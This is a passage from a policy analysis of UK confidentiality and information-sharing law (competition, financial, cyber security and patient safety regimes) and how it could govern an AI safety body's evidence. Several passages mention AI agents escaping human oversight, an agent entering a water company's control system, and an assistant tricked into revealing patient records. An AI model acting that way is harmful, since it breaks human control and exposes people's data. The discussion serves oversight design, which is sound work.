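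The threat of prosecution also encourages officials to withhold information, because they risk a criminal record if they disclose too much but face no comparable personal risk for withholding too much. The CMA still publishes long decisions, which suggests that an organisation can manage this pressure, but it has experienced lawyers and a well-established process. A new AI body would have neither at first, and its staff might avoid naming products even when the law allowed it.

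Applying the rules in Part 9 to an AI body would not require it to publish anything. The CMA has to publish many of its merger and market decisions, but those duties come from other parts of the Enterprise Act. If Parliament copied Part 9's restriction on disclosure and its gateways without adding a duty to publish, the AI body could withhold even a finding that a model on sale was dangerous, and anyone who wanted to challenge the failure to publish would have to go to the High Court.

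## The financial regulators under section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervise most of Britain's banks, insurers and investment firms. The FCA deals mainly with how firms treat customers and markets, and the PRA deals with whether firms are financially sound. The two regulators replaced the Financial Services Authority (FSA) in 2013. They see firms' loan books, internal emails and plans for surviving a crisis, and section 348 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* forbids them to disclose most of this information.

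### What the bar covers

Under section 348, information is "confidential information" if it relates to anyone's business or other affairs and the regulator received it for the purposes of its functions under the Act. As under Part 9, it makes no difference whether the firm had to provide the information or volunteered it, and nobody has to show that disclosure would cause harm. If an AI body had the same rule, a developer's email about meeting times would be as confidential as a safeguard design (c).

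The definition covers what a regulator "received", so it raises the same doubt about test scores (b) as the Enterprise Act's phrase "comes to".

Unless a gateway applies, disclosure needs the same two consents as under Part 9, from the supplier of the information and from the person it concerns. The bar on disclosure binds the regulators' current and former staff, their contractors and experts, and anyone who obtains the information from them "directly or indirectly". Section 348 sets no end date, so it would still cover a safeguard design that the developer abandoned years ago.

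The section has two exceptions. Its bar on disclosure, like Part 9's, ends once someone has lawfully made the information public. The bar also does not apply to a summary or combined figures from which readers cannot work out anything about a particular person or company. The FCA can therefore publish the total number of mortgage complaints without any lender's consent.

This second exception would cover most of the pooled figures in AISI's trends report. It works less well in an industry with few members. Britain has hundreds of mortgage lenders, but only a few companies build frontier models. A statement that "one developer's newest model failed" might identify the company to anyone who knew who had launched a model that month, so a cautious body would have to consider what its readers already know.

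### Gateways written by the Treasury

Section 349 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* allows disclosure without consent if it helps someone carry out a public function and Treasury regulations permit it. The main regulations are the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) Regulations 2001*, which have separate provisions for disclosures between public authorities, for criminal investigations and for certain other proceedings. They also restrict what recipients may do with the information, and their schedules list the bodies that may give and receive it. The Treasury can change those lists without a new Act, as it did in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) (Amendment) Regulations 2014*.

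This flexibility would suit AI, since nobody can predict which agencies will need a warning about a model in five years. It also gives ministers considerable control. Section 349 lets the Treasury authorise the regulators to pass information to the Treasury or the business department "for any purpose". A developer might be willing to let a safety tester have its computing figures (e) but much less willing to let them reach the officials negotiating its next data centre.

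The power extends to foreign bodies whose legal functions are similar to those of British bodies. It could be more useful to an AI body than Part 9's overseas gateways, which depend on law enforcement. CAISI could qualify if American law gave it functions comparable to the British body's and the regulations covered it.

The broadest gateway in the 2001 regulations lets a regulator disclose information to anyone to carry out its own functions. It resembles on paper the gateway that the CMA uses to publish its decisions, but has been narrower in practice. While the UK was a member of the EU, EU law governed much of the information about banks and generally let it reach the public only in summary or aggregate form. After *Ingenious Media*, a court would probably also ask whether publication actually helped the regulator to regulate.

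The larger difference is who weighs the harm. Under section 244 of the Enterprise Act, the CMA must consider the damage to a company each time it discloses something. Sections 348 and 349 don't require this. Instead, the Treasury weighs the harm in advance, when it decides which recipients and purposes to allow and what conditions to attach. An official who finds that a product is dangerous can't disclose confidential information about it merely because the public would benefit. But if a gateway applies, those sections don't require the official to remove damaging details, though general public law and human rights law might.

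Part 9 of the Enterprise Act, rather than section 348, covers information that the FCA receives for its competition law functions. A bank's pricing data can therefore be subject to different rules depending on which FCA team asked for it. Parliament could divide an AI body's work in the same way, with a strict bar on disclosure for models under test and a more flexible one for market studies.

### The offence and the defence

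Section 352 makes it an offence to disclose confidential information in breach of section 348. The maximum penalty is two years' imprisonment, the same as under Part 9. Misusing information received through a gateway is a lesser offence, with a maximum of three months' imprisonment.

Unlike Part 9, section 352 includes a defence. The accused must prove that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that the information was confidential, and that they took all reasonable precautions to avoid committing the offence. This would help a hospital's IT manager who forwarded a warning without realising where it had come from, but would be of little use to an official who knew that the information was confidential and wrongly believed that a gateway applied.

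### Requests for information and court disputes

Section 348 is a statutory bar on disclosure, so section 44 of FOIA exempts any information that section 348 covers. In *Slann v Information Commissioner and Financial Services Authority* (2006), the Information Tribunal held that the FSA did not have to seek the firm's consent. A regulator can therefore refuse a request even when the firm might have agreed to disclosure.

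In *Real Estate Opportunities v Aberdeen Asset Managers Jersey* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that section 348 did not stop people from disclosing information they held independently of the regulator. The case concerned whether a party to a lawsuit could hand over material connected with an FSA investigation. By the same reasoning, a developer could publish its own safeguard design, and a court could order the developer to produce it. The developer would have to be more careful with anything it had learned about a rival from the regulator's questions.

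### The Royal Bank of Scotland report

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) came close to collapse in October 2008, and the government eventually put £45.5 billion into it. The FSA investigated with help from the accountancy firm PwC. On 2 December 2010 it announced the outcome in a statement of a few hundred words. The FSA had found bad decisions at RBS, above all the purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, but no fraud or lack of integrity, and it would take no further enforcement action.

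The Financial Services Authority (FSA) was not going to publish anything more about the Royal Bank of Scotland. It normally published its findings about a firm only when it punished someone, and in this case it had decided not to. Taxpayers, who by then owned most of the bank, could not see the reasons for that decision or judge how well the FSA had supervised the bank.

Members of Parliament objected, led by Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Within two weeks the FSA's chairman, Lord Turner, agreed to produce a fuller report, but section 348 required the FSA to get consent from RBS and from anyone else who had supplied the information or whom it concerned. RBS cooperated. The FSA also had to let anyone it planned to criticise comment on the draft. The Treasury Committee appointed two outside experts, Sir David Walker and Bill Knight, to check that the report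 was a fair account of the evidence.

The 452-page report appeared on 12 December 2011, a year after the short statement. It explained how RBS had run short of capital and relied too heavily on short-term borrowing. RBS had bid for ABN AMRO after receiving little more than two folders of documents and a CD about it, a detail that became notorious. The FSA also admitted serious faults in its own supervision. The FSA did not publish PwC's report.

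The short statement and the long report drew largely on the same investigation. The long report appeared mainly because Parliament pressed for it and RBS, which was largely state-owned, was willing to cooperate. A private AI developer would have less reason to agree to the publication of an unflattering history of its safety failures. Section 348 had protected the FSA as well as RBS, because a regulator can hardly explain its own mistakes without describing the firm it was supervising. Parliament partly addressed this problem in the Financial Services Act 2012, which requires the regulators to investigate and report to the Treasury when serious regulatory failings may have contributed to certain harmful events.

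A later dispute over RBS ended in publication without full consent. The FCA had commissioned a report from the consultancy Promontory on how the bank's Global Restructuring Group had treated struggling small businesses. In 2017 the FCA published only summaries, relying on the confidentiality rules. The Treasury Committee ordered the FCA to hand over the full report and published it in February 2018 under parliamentary privilege, which protects Parliament's proceedings from challenge in the courts. A select committee could do the same with an AI body's findings, although few committees have staff who could judge whether a technical annex was safe to publish.

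### What the bank stress tests publish

Since 2014 the Bank of England has regularly published stress test results for named banks, based partly on information that section 348 would ordinarily protect. In a stress test, the Bank describes a hypothetical recession, and it and the banks estimate how much capital each bank would lose. The test was annual at first. Under the approach the Bank set out for 2025 onwards, it takes place every other year and covers the largest and most important banks.

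The latest results that name individual banks, published on 2 December 2025, cover seven banks. The scenario included a 5% fall in UK output and unemployment of 8.5%. The table, taken from the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), shows each bank's core capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. The two middle columns show the lowest percentage in the scenario, before and after the bank took steps such as cutting its costs or its lending.

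| Bank | Start | Low point before action | Low point after action | Minimum required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | 13.5% | 8.8% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| HSBC | 14.9% | 10.8% | 11.9% | 5.8% |
| Lloyds | 14.2% | 10.2% | 10.9% | 5.9% |
| Nationwide | 19.5% | 13.7% | 14.5% | 6.5% |
| NatWest | 13.6% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| Santander UK | 14.8% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| Standard Chartered | 14.2% | 8.6% | 9.8% | 6.1% |
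| All seven | 14.5% | 10.2% | 11.0% | 6.2% |

Every bank stayed above its minimum, and Barclays came closest, with 2.1 percentage points to spare. The Bank also published each bank's projected dividends, bonuses and losses on loans and trading.

The results combine the banks' own forecasts with the Bank of England's corrections, but the main tables do not show how much it corrected each forecast, so investors cannot tell from them which banks were too optimistic. The test also helps the PRA set extra capital buffers for individual banks, and the PRA keeps those buffers secret. Some banks told the Bank of England that they wanted more private information about their results, while some market analysts wanted more published detail.

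Section 348 has no exception for stress tests. A bank could consent to publication, but the most likely legal basis is the gateway for the regulator's own functions. The Bank of England uses the test to set capital requirements, and it counts public confidence and accountability to Parliament among the benefits. EU banking law also had an express exception to its secrecy rules that let regulators publish stress test results. It had no comparable exception for a history of why a bank had failed, which helps explain why the FSA's task in 2011 was much harder.

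The Bank of England also told banks in advance, in *Stress testing the UK banking system*, its guide to the 2025 test, that it would publish their individual results. All seven banks appeared in the same table on the same day, so none could treat publication as a punishment. The Bank has also published bad results, as in 2016, when RBS fell short and had to produce a new plan to raise its capital.

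### Could model evaluations follow the same pattern?

Much of this would work well for AI. A body could announce a fixed set of tests, run them on every frontier model on sale and publish one table with a short explanation. In place of the columns before and after management action, the table could show each model's results with and without its safeguards. Readers would see how much the safeguards achieved without learning how they worked. Banks would be among those readers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warned that advances in frontier AI were making cyber risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

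But a capital ratio has a legal definition, and accountants and regulators have spent decades arguing over how to calculate it. AI evaluation has no equivalent. Two competent teams can get different results from the same model because one gave it different tools or more time, so a table might reflect the testers' choices as much as differences between the models. Publication would also need to be faster. The 2025 stress test was designed to take about 11 months, and a table of AI models that took as long would be badly out of date.

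The Bank of England publishes its stress-test scenario in advance, including quarterly unemployment figures. An AI body would have to keep its test questions secret, as AISI does with the details of its methods. Outsiders would have to take more on trust, and a developer with a poor score would find it harder to check whether the test was fair.

A bad result also has different effects. A bank that falls short can raise capital, and the Bank of England can make it do so. If a model scores highly for helping with cyber attacks, criminals can use the score to decide which model to use, and the developer may have no quick remedy. Developers can also stop giving AISI early access, whereas Britain's largest banks cannot realistically decline the test.

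The Bank does not publish named results for every test. When it explores unfamiliar risks, such as climate change, it says it expects to publish only totals, in detail that depends on how novel the risk is and how uncertain the projections are. It treats tests that rely mainly on its own estimates the same way. By that standard, most measurements of dangerous AI capabilities should be treated like the exploratory exercises for now. Named results are better suited to tests of safeguards on models already on sale, where the method is settled enough for a developer to repeat it and a poor score does not reveal a usable attack.

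### The FCA's plan to name firms under investigation

Naming a firm under investigation singles it out, often years before anyone knows whether it did anything wrong, whereas stress tests treat every large bank alike. The FCA usually publishes a firm's name at the end of an investigation, when it imposes a penalty. Its policy was to announce an investigation earlier only in exceptional circumstances.

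In February 2024 the FCA proposed to replace this with a broader public interest test. The FCA would decide case by case whether to announce an investigation and name the firm, and would normally give the firm no more than one business day's notice. It argued that announcements would deter misconduct, encourage witnesses to come forward and show the public that it was acting. It generally did not plan to name individuals.

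Banks and their trade associations reacted furiously. They said that announcing an investigation could drive away a firm's customers and depress its share price, and that the harm would remain if the FCA later dropped the case, as it did in most investigations. Critics also said the plan would undermine the FCA's new duty to support the international competitiveness of the British economy. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Jeremy Hunt, asked the FCA to reconsider.

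The FCA replied that other British regulators already announced their investigations. In November 2024 it offered a compromise, under which it would consider the likely effect on the firm, give the firm ten business days to object, and give a further two days' notice if it decided to go ahead with an announcement. A House of Lords committee was not persuaded, and in February 2025 it published a report called *Naming and shaming: how not to regulate*.

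On 12 March 2025 the FCA abandoned the public interest test, citing the lack of consensus, and kept the rule on exceptional circumstances. It went ahead with some less controversial changes. It would confirm investigations that the firm or another authority had already made public, and warn consumers more readily about suspected unlawful activity by unauthorised firms. It also planned to publish more about the issues it was investigating, without naming the firms.

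The FCA's plan to name firms under investigation failed because firms and politicians thought it unfair to publicise a suspicion, not because of section 348. A regulator's decision to open an investigation is arguably its own information rather than information it received, so the FCA could consider announcing the name while keeping the evidence confidential. The unfairness objection would apply about as strongly if an AI body announced that it was "looking into" a named model, but much less if it published a completed test that the developer had been able to check and answer.

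The FCA's fallback of describing cases anonymously is also easier in finance. The FCA oversees tens of thousands of firms, so "an insurer" reveals little about which firm is involved. There are very few frontier AI developers, so people would try to guess which one "a frontier AI developer" meant, and innocent companies might suffer along with the one under investigation.

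## Information sharing in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The secrecy rules for the CMA and the financial regulators long predate frontier AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which is still before Parliament, would give the regulators of essential services new gateways for sharing information. A clause added in October 2026 deals with AI agents that escape human oversight or control.

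### The Bill's progress and the regime it amends

The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025. It passed the Commons on 16 June 2026 and went through committee in the Lords in early September, according to Parliament's page for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords agreed the AI clause on 26 October. The Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' own amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The text can still change until both Houses agree, though a clause the government proposed will probably survive.

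The Bill amends the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018. These regulations require operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and some digital service providers, to protect their systems and report serious incidents. According to a minister's speech carried by Westminster Brief, the Bill extends them to data centres, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) and large load controllers (companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity use).

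The Bill would give regulators more information to share. Companies would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with the NCSC receiving both. They would also have to report some incidents that compromised a system's security without interrupting the service. If an AI agent gained access to a water company's control system and did nothing with it, the company might well have to report that.

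### Gateways to public authorities and departments

UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025) place the rules on sharing and using information in clause 18 of the Bill as introduced, and the powers to demand information in clause 20. According to the government's factsheet on information sharing, published with the Bill, clause 18 is meant to resolve an ambiguity in the present Regulations about whom a regulator may share information with. This ambiguity creates uncertainty for companies and adds administrative burdens and costs for regulators.

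The Bill's first new gateway allows NIS regulators and other UK public authorities to share information with each other. The Information Commission, the successor to the Information Commissioner, will supervise digital and managed service providers under the Bill. The factsheet gives the example of the Commission exchanging information with HMRC, Companies House and the Office for National Statistics to judge which providers pose the greatest risk. HMRC's statutory bar on disclosure need not prevent this, because it does not apply where other legislation permits disclosure.

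The gateway permits disclosure only for purposes set out in the NIS Regulations. At present these include carrying out regulators' functions, protecting national security, and preventing or prosecuting crime. A regulator that learned of an unfixed weakness in an AI product could therefore warn the regulator of another sector whose companies used the product. It would find it harder to justify a disclosure meant to help a public body negotiate a lower price for the same product.

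A second gateway lets NIS regulators exchange information with government departments, which the current Regulations do not expressly allow. The permitted purposes are:

- evaluating the NIS regime and the security and resilience of essential and digital services
- assessing and developing policy on cyber security and resilience, national security and data centre services.

AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, so this gateway could give it access to information that a company had been compelled to give its regulator. For example, AISI might learn how an agent had behaved inside a power company's network, which it would not necessarily learn through a voluntary agreement with the developer. AISI could also use the gateway to alert the energy regulator to a weakness (d), provided the final wording overrides the duty of confidence that AISI owes the developer, as modern gateways usually do.

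Developers have more reason to worry about the reference to data centre policy. A regulator could pass a data centre's energy and computing figures (e) to officials deciding where to encourage new sites, and those officials may also be negotiating with the developer that rents the building. The Financial Services and Markets Act creates a similar risk by letting the Treasury authorise disclosure to two departments for any purpose. The Bill's list of purposes is narrower and does not include industrial strategy or government procurement as such.

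### Provider lists for GCHQ

The Bill also allows regulators to give GCHQ lists of registered digital and managed service providers. The government's stated aim is for GCHQ to be able to see which registered companies might need help during a large attack and decide whom to contact first.

Sharing these lists is the least sensitive of the new information flows. If a developer appeared on a list, GCHQ would learn that the company was registered, but nothing about its models. The permission to share lists does not cover incident reports or safeguard designs (c), which would have to be shared under another power.

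### Relevance and proportionality

Information shared through the gateway between regulators and other public authorities must be relevant and proportionate to the purpose of the disclosure. For example, a regulator might want to warn hospitals that a widely used AI assistant can be tricked into revealing patient records. The hospitals need to know which version has the flaw and which feature to switch off. Sending them the developer's full safeguard design would be disproportionate, even though it is relevant.

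The proportionality test resembles section 244 of the Enterprise Act, which requires the CMA to consider how far it needs to disclose commercial information that could harm a business. But section 244 lists the interests the CMA must weigh, while under the proportionality test the regulator has to identify them itself. That flexibility helps in an emergency, but it gives a developer fewer specific grounds for a challenge if a regulator shares too much. A court would probably have to decide afterwards what a proportionate disclosure would have contained.

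### Onward disclosure and the company's consent

The Bill lets anyone who receives information under the Regulations pass it on for a purpose set out in the Regulations. For any other purpose, they need the consent of any identifiable business the information relates to.

Under the current Regulations, the regulator that shared the information can agree to its use for another purpose. The Bill would require agreement from any company identifiable from the information. This is a weaker requirement than the consent gateway in Part 9 of the Enterprise Act, which also requires agreement from the person who supplied the information. If a cloud provider reported an incident involving a developer's model, both companies would probably be identifiable, so both would have to agree before a recipient used the report for an unrelated purpose.

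The consent rule should not delay urgent warnings. An NCSC official who uses a report about a weakness (d) to alert a hospital trust is acting for a security purpose, so would not normally need the developer's permission. A department would need permission to use the same report in a consultation on copyright.

A recipient does not need to ask for consent if no business is identifiable, but there are so few frontier developers that removing the company's name will rarely prevent identification.

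The rule could also have the odd effect of making a document harder to obtain through a freedom of information request to a department that received it than through one to the regulator that first collected it. The Bill's gateways permit a regulator to share information but do not impose a general bar on disclosure like section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act. To withhold an incident report, the regulator would therefore have to rely on FOIA's ordinary exemptions, most of which involve weighing the public interest. A department that had received the report could argue that the limit on onward disclosure prohibited release and that section 44's absolute exemption therefore applied.

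The factsheet does not suggest that an official who broke the onward disclosure rule would commit a crime, whereas the Enterprise Act and the Financial Services and Markets Act both provide for imprisonment for unlawful disclosure. A developer whose information was wrongly disclosed under the NIS rules would more likely seek judicial review or sue for breach of confidence, unless the disclosure also fell under the Official Secrets Act.

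### Sharing abroad

According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, in October 2026 the government proposed to limit international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

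For an AI body, this approach would have a clear advantage over the CMA's overseas gateways, which largely exclude the American institute CAISI because it is not an enforcement body. A rule based on geography would not exclude CAISI for that reason, but any disclosure would still have to serve a permitted purpose.

But geography is a crude guide to how well a recipient will protect confidential information. The CMA must consider whether the other country protects such information adequately before it uses its main overseas gateways. A list of countries settles part of that question in advance. It would allow disclosure to a small agency with poor security in a listed country, and it would exclude the government AI safety institutes of Japan, Singapore and South Korea however careful they were. An unfixed weakness (d) in a model that hospitals use worldwide is as dangerous in those three countries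 as in listed ones.

A warning could still reach Japan despite the restriction. The developer could send one itself, and GCHQ has separate legal powers to share information for its own purposes. But a regulator would have to arrange for one of them to do so while the weakness remained open to attack. The consent rule would also be hard to enforce once information had left the UK, because a foreign agency's own law might require it to disclose what it held.

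### National security directions that a company cannot reveal

The Bill lets ministers direct regulated companies to take action when a threat to their systems puts national security at risk. They could tell an energy company to install a fix, for example, or to stop using a supplier's product. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) included a government amendment revising the summary of these powers, which described directions given "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". As introduced, the Bill set the maximum penalty for ignoring a direction at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

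Ministers can also require the recipient not to disclose a direction. This is sensible because attackers who learned of an order to stop using a product by a certain date would know that it had a serious flaw and how long they had to exploit it.

A non-disclosure requirement disadvantages people outside the arrangement. If ministers ordered a power company to switch off a named AI agent and keep the order secret, a water company using the same agent would learn nothing from the power company. The developer might not find out why it had lost a customer. Ministers could warn both of them, but the requirement would leave that decision entirely to the government.

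MPs were concerned about who would check such decisions. On 10 February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the minister to confirm that some person or mechanism in Parliament could scrutinise directions that ministers had redacted for national security reasons. The minister answered "Yes." Spencer returned to the exchange in a point of order on 24 February, after committee members had received a letter (Hansard, 2026). The minister's answer left open which members would see the full text and how soon. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, would be a natural choice, but a direction about an AI model might also need someone who could judge the technical case for it.

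### The clause on losing control of an AI agent

On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the Bill could better protect essential services against AI cyber and loss of control risks. He mentioned the reporting of near misses and a way to ensure that AI incidents were properly understood, "so lessons are shared". A week later the government tabled the new clause, which concerns incidents in which people lose oversight or control of an AI agent. According to Telecompaper, it is meant to help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and consultation with industry are to follow.

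The clause therefore provides the basis for a system of investigation, but inspectors cannot use it to demand anything from a developer until ministers make the regulations.

Smith said the regulations might eventually allow inspections of AI companies, tests of their platforms, orders requiring developers to test their own models, and sanctions for refusal. Under the existing NIS Regulations, an inspector can enter premises, examine or copy documents, remove equipment and speak to staff. In an AI investigation, the useful documents would include the agent's instructions and records of its actions, its permissions and the safeguards that should have stopped it.

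Investigators might also need the model itself. AISI's study of Mythos 5, for example, depended on rerunning the model in simulation. Investigators can see what an agent did from a log, but repeating the run under different conditions helps them understand why. If the regulations covered only documents, investigators would still depend on the developer's goodwill to rerun the model.

The regulations will still have to define a loss of control precisely enough for a company to recognise one. An agent that deletes the wrong file has acted against its user's wishes, but few people would want a national investigation into it. The regulations will also have to settle whether near misses count, who investigates and what happens to the evidence.

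Parliament can normally approve or reject regulations but not amend them, so the scope of the power in the Act matters a great deal. The House of Lords committee that examines such powers reported on the Bill on 21 July, three months before the clause appeared.

### Would it cover model developers?

The clause is about incidents involving a loss of oversight or control, and it belongs to a Bill about the security of essential and digital services. It does not create a general licence for AI companies or a duty to submit every new model for testing. Smith therefore overstated its reach in writing that it "would give the government powers to regulate AI companies located anywhere in the world". Its narrower scope is easier to reconcile with the government's rejection of compulsory independent testing, because ministers can consistently want to investigate an accident at a power company while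 refusing to require a test before every launch.

Smith's explanation of how the Bill would reach developers is narrower than the opening claim. Smith wrote that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the developer could fall within the Bill as a critical supplier. A regulator would first have to designate the developer. Under the Bill as introduced, the developer would have to supply goods or services directly to a regulated company and rely on network and information systems to do so. A failure of those systems would also have to be capable of disrupting the regulated service and significantly affecting the economy or daily life in the UK.

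Smith extended the argument to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but it is much less convincing there. If a developer posts a model online and has no further dealings with the energy company that downloads it, it is hard to describe the developer as a direct supplier. An outage at the developer also would not stop the energy company's copy from working.

A developer could also come under the Bill because of another part of its business. The table applies the main categories in the Bill as introduced to companies that build frontier models.

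| Category | When a developer might qualify |
|---|---|
| Digital service provider | It sells access to models in a way that counts as cloud computing, or runs a search engine |
| Managed service provider | It manages customers' IT systems under contract, perhaps using agents |
| Data centre operator | It runs a sufficiently large data centre in the UK |
| Critical supplier | A regulator designates it because a regulated company depends on it |

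The first row is the most uncertain. The legal definition of cloud computing refers to shared computing resources that customers can use on demand, which fits the hosting of a model better than the model itself. The August running list of amendments included a probing amendment on whether AI products would count as a relevant digital service. Peers use such amendments to get an explanation from ministers, so the answer may appear in the debate rather than in the Bill.

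None of these categories depends on building a frontier model. A developer could train the most capable model in the world and stay outside the Bill until it supplied a covered service in the UK or a regulator designated it. An unannounced model and its release date (a) would normally still be covered by AISI's voluntary agreements. The NIS Regulations already apply to foreign companies that sell cloud services in Britain, so reaching companies abroad is not new, contrary to what Smith's article suggests.

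AISI's own accident in July 2026 may show another gap, because it happened during a government test rather than in the running of an essential service. An almost identical accident could fall outside the regulations unless they covered government testers or research.

Smith's complaint about scrutiny was better founded. Peers agreed the clause a week after it was tabled, which left very little time to examine a new power over such a fast-moving technology. Smith expected the day of the agreement to be either House's only real chance to do so, but the Commons had another in November.

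The article also warned that regulation could delay British access to models. It cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The new clause cannot have caused those delays, but they show that companies already treat Britain differently from their home market. A developer might wait longer if it feared an open-ended power of inspection.

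### Who could see the evidence

The rules protecting evidence from an AI investigation would depend on who gathered it. If the regulations assigned the investigation to an existing NIS regulator and applied the ordinary sharing rules, the evidence would be subject to the Bill's gateways, its relevance and proportionality test, and its requirement for consent to unrelated uses. The regulator could give AISI an AI agent's logs to analyse, but AISI could not reuse them in a report on the AI market without consent.

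If ministers appointed AISI's experts as investigators directly, the regulations would need to state whether the same limits applied. Otherwise, the main protection would be the common law rule in *Marcel*, which allows the evidence to be used only for the purposes for which Parliament granted the power to obtain it. Those purposes would clearly include preventing another loss of control but not helping a customer sue the developer, although a court could still order AISI to produce the evidence.

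That possibility matters because an investigation depends on what people are willing to admit. An engineer who ignored an alarm may be the only person who knows why. The ordinary NIS rules on sharing were designed for regulators, who use information for enforcement as well as learning. The relevance and proportionality requirements would not prevent a regulator from using the engineer's account in a penalty decision. If ministers want candid evidence, they will have to protect it separately in the regulations.

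### Publishing what went wrong

Narayan's aim of sharing lessons does not create a duty to publish them. The existing Regulations let a regulator or the NCSC tell the public about an incident at an essential service when public awareness is necessary to handle it or prevent another. The regulator or the NCSC must consult the operator first and can decide to publish nothing. The AI regulations could add a duty to publish a report after each investigation, but ministers have so far committed only to further legislation and consultation.

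The Bill's clearest duty to inform outsiders is to customers. According to Business Quarter, after sending a full incident report, digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators would have to identify the customers likely to have been harmed, give them relevant details and keep them informed as the incident developed. If an agent damaged several companies' files through a managed service, the provider would have to warn those companies. Another company considering the same product would receive the warning only if a customer passed it on or a regulator chose to publish it.

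Government can publish lessons from security work without revealing secrets. In the same October statement, Narayan announced that two government pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. The totals indicated the scale of the problem to Parliament without helping an attacker locate the vulnerabilities. An account of an AI accident would need more detail to be useful, such as which permission the agent should not have had and which alarm failed. Investigators could usually publish both without revealing the exact words that had triggered the agent's behaviour.

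## Protected evidence in health and air accident investigations

People who have made a mistake are more likely to describe it honestly if nobody can use the account against them later. British law on health and air accident investigations rests on that assumption. Investigators must keep interviews and other raw evidence secret, but they must also publish what they conclude from it. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act and section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act restrict disclosure but impose no duty to publish conclusions. Ministers will have to decide whether to include such a duty when they write the rules for evidence gathered after AI agent incidents.

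### The Health Services Safety Investigations Body

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) began work as a statutory body in October 2023. Under Part 4 of the *Health and Care Act 2022*, it investigates incidents in English health care that have or may have implications for patient safety. It looks for risks and ways to reduce them, and is not allowed to assess blame or legal liability. Its investigators can enter premises, seize documents and require people to answer questions, though nobody has to provide information that might incriminate them.

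Section 122 forbids HSSIB and its staff from disclosing "protected material". This is any information, document or object they hold for the purposes of investigations that relates to a patient safety incident and is not already lawfully public. It includes material about incidents HSSIB decides not to investigate. It also includes investigators' own notes and analysis, because the definition covers whatever HSSIB holds, not just what it received. Similar wording for an AI body would remove the doubt about test scores (b) by making them secret until the body reported on them.

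Schedule 14 to the *Health and Care Act 2022* permits disclosure in these cases:

- within HSSIB, or to an outsider such as an expert, when an investigation requires it
- to investigate or prosecute people who obstruct or mislead HSSIB, or who leak its material
- to address a serious and continuing risk to patients or the public
- when the High Court orders it.

The health secretary can add exceptions by regulation, but cannot write one for a particular incident.

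The safety exception would suit an unfixed weakness (d) in an AI model. It applies only if HSSIB's Chief Investigator reasonably believes that the disclosure is necessary and that the recipient can do something about the risk. HSSIB may disclose only what the recipient needs.

Police and regulators generally cannot use their other statutory powers to demand or seize protected material. They have to apply to the High Court, which can order disclosure only if the interests of justice outweigh the harm of deterring people from giving information to investigations and of setting back improvements in health care safety. This is much stronger protection than the common law gave the documents in *Marcel*.

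Staff who leak protected material commit an offence only if they know or suspect that the law prohibits the disclosure. An official who honestly misunderstood an exception would therefore have a defence, which they would not have under Part 9 of the Enterprise Act. The maximum penalty is a fine.

When HSSIB completes an investigation, it must publish a report setting out its findings of fact, its analysis and any recommendations. It must also announce when it starts an investigation and give reasons if it abandons one. AISI has no comparable duty.

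Before publishing a report, HSSIB shows a draft to anyone the report could harm, and it must explain any decision not to take their comments into account. Organisations that receive recommendations must reply in writing with the action they propose. The report can include protected material if the benefit to patients outweighs the risk of deterring future witnesses, but it cannot name witnesses or people involved in the incident without their consent. Courts, employment tribunals and professional regulators cannot use the report as evidence unless the High Court allows it.

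### The plan to move HSSIB into a regulator

In May 2026 the government proposed to abolish HSSIB and give its work to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health providers and can prosecute them. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheet on the plan, *Health Bill* (2026), the secrecy rules would have continued, and a separate unit inside the CQC would have held the protected material.

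HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, told MPs in June that the draft clauses could give anyone working at the CQC access to protected evidence. She added that people might assume the two bodies shared information merely because their staff had the same kind of email address (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witness*, 2026). The CQC also had doubts. According to Patient Safety Learning, a patient safety charity, the CQC described a case in which its regulatory staff might ask a court to admit an investigation report while its investigators opposed the request.

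Ministers dropped the plan in October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026), and the Department of Health and Social Care revised its fact sheet on 22 October to say that HSSIB would keep its current status. An AI body that both investigated accidents and fined developers would probably face the same suspicion, even if Parliament carefully separated its investigation and enforcement files.

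### The Air Accidents Investigation Branch

The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) is part of the Department for Transport. AISI's position inside a government department would therefore not prevent Parliament from giving AISI's evidence similar protection.

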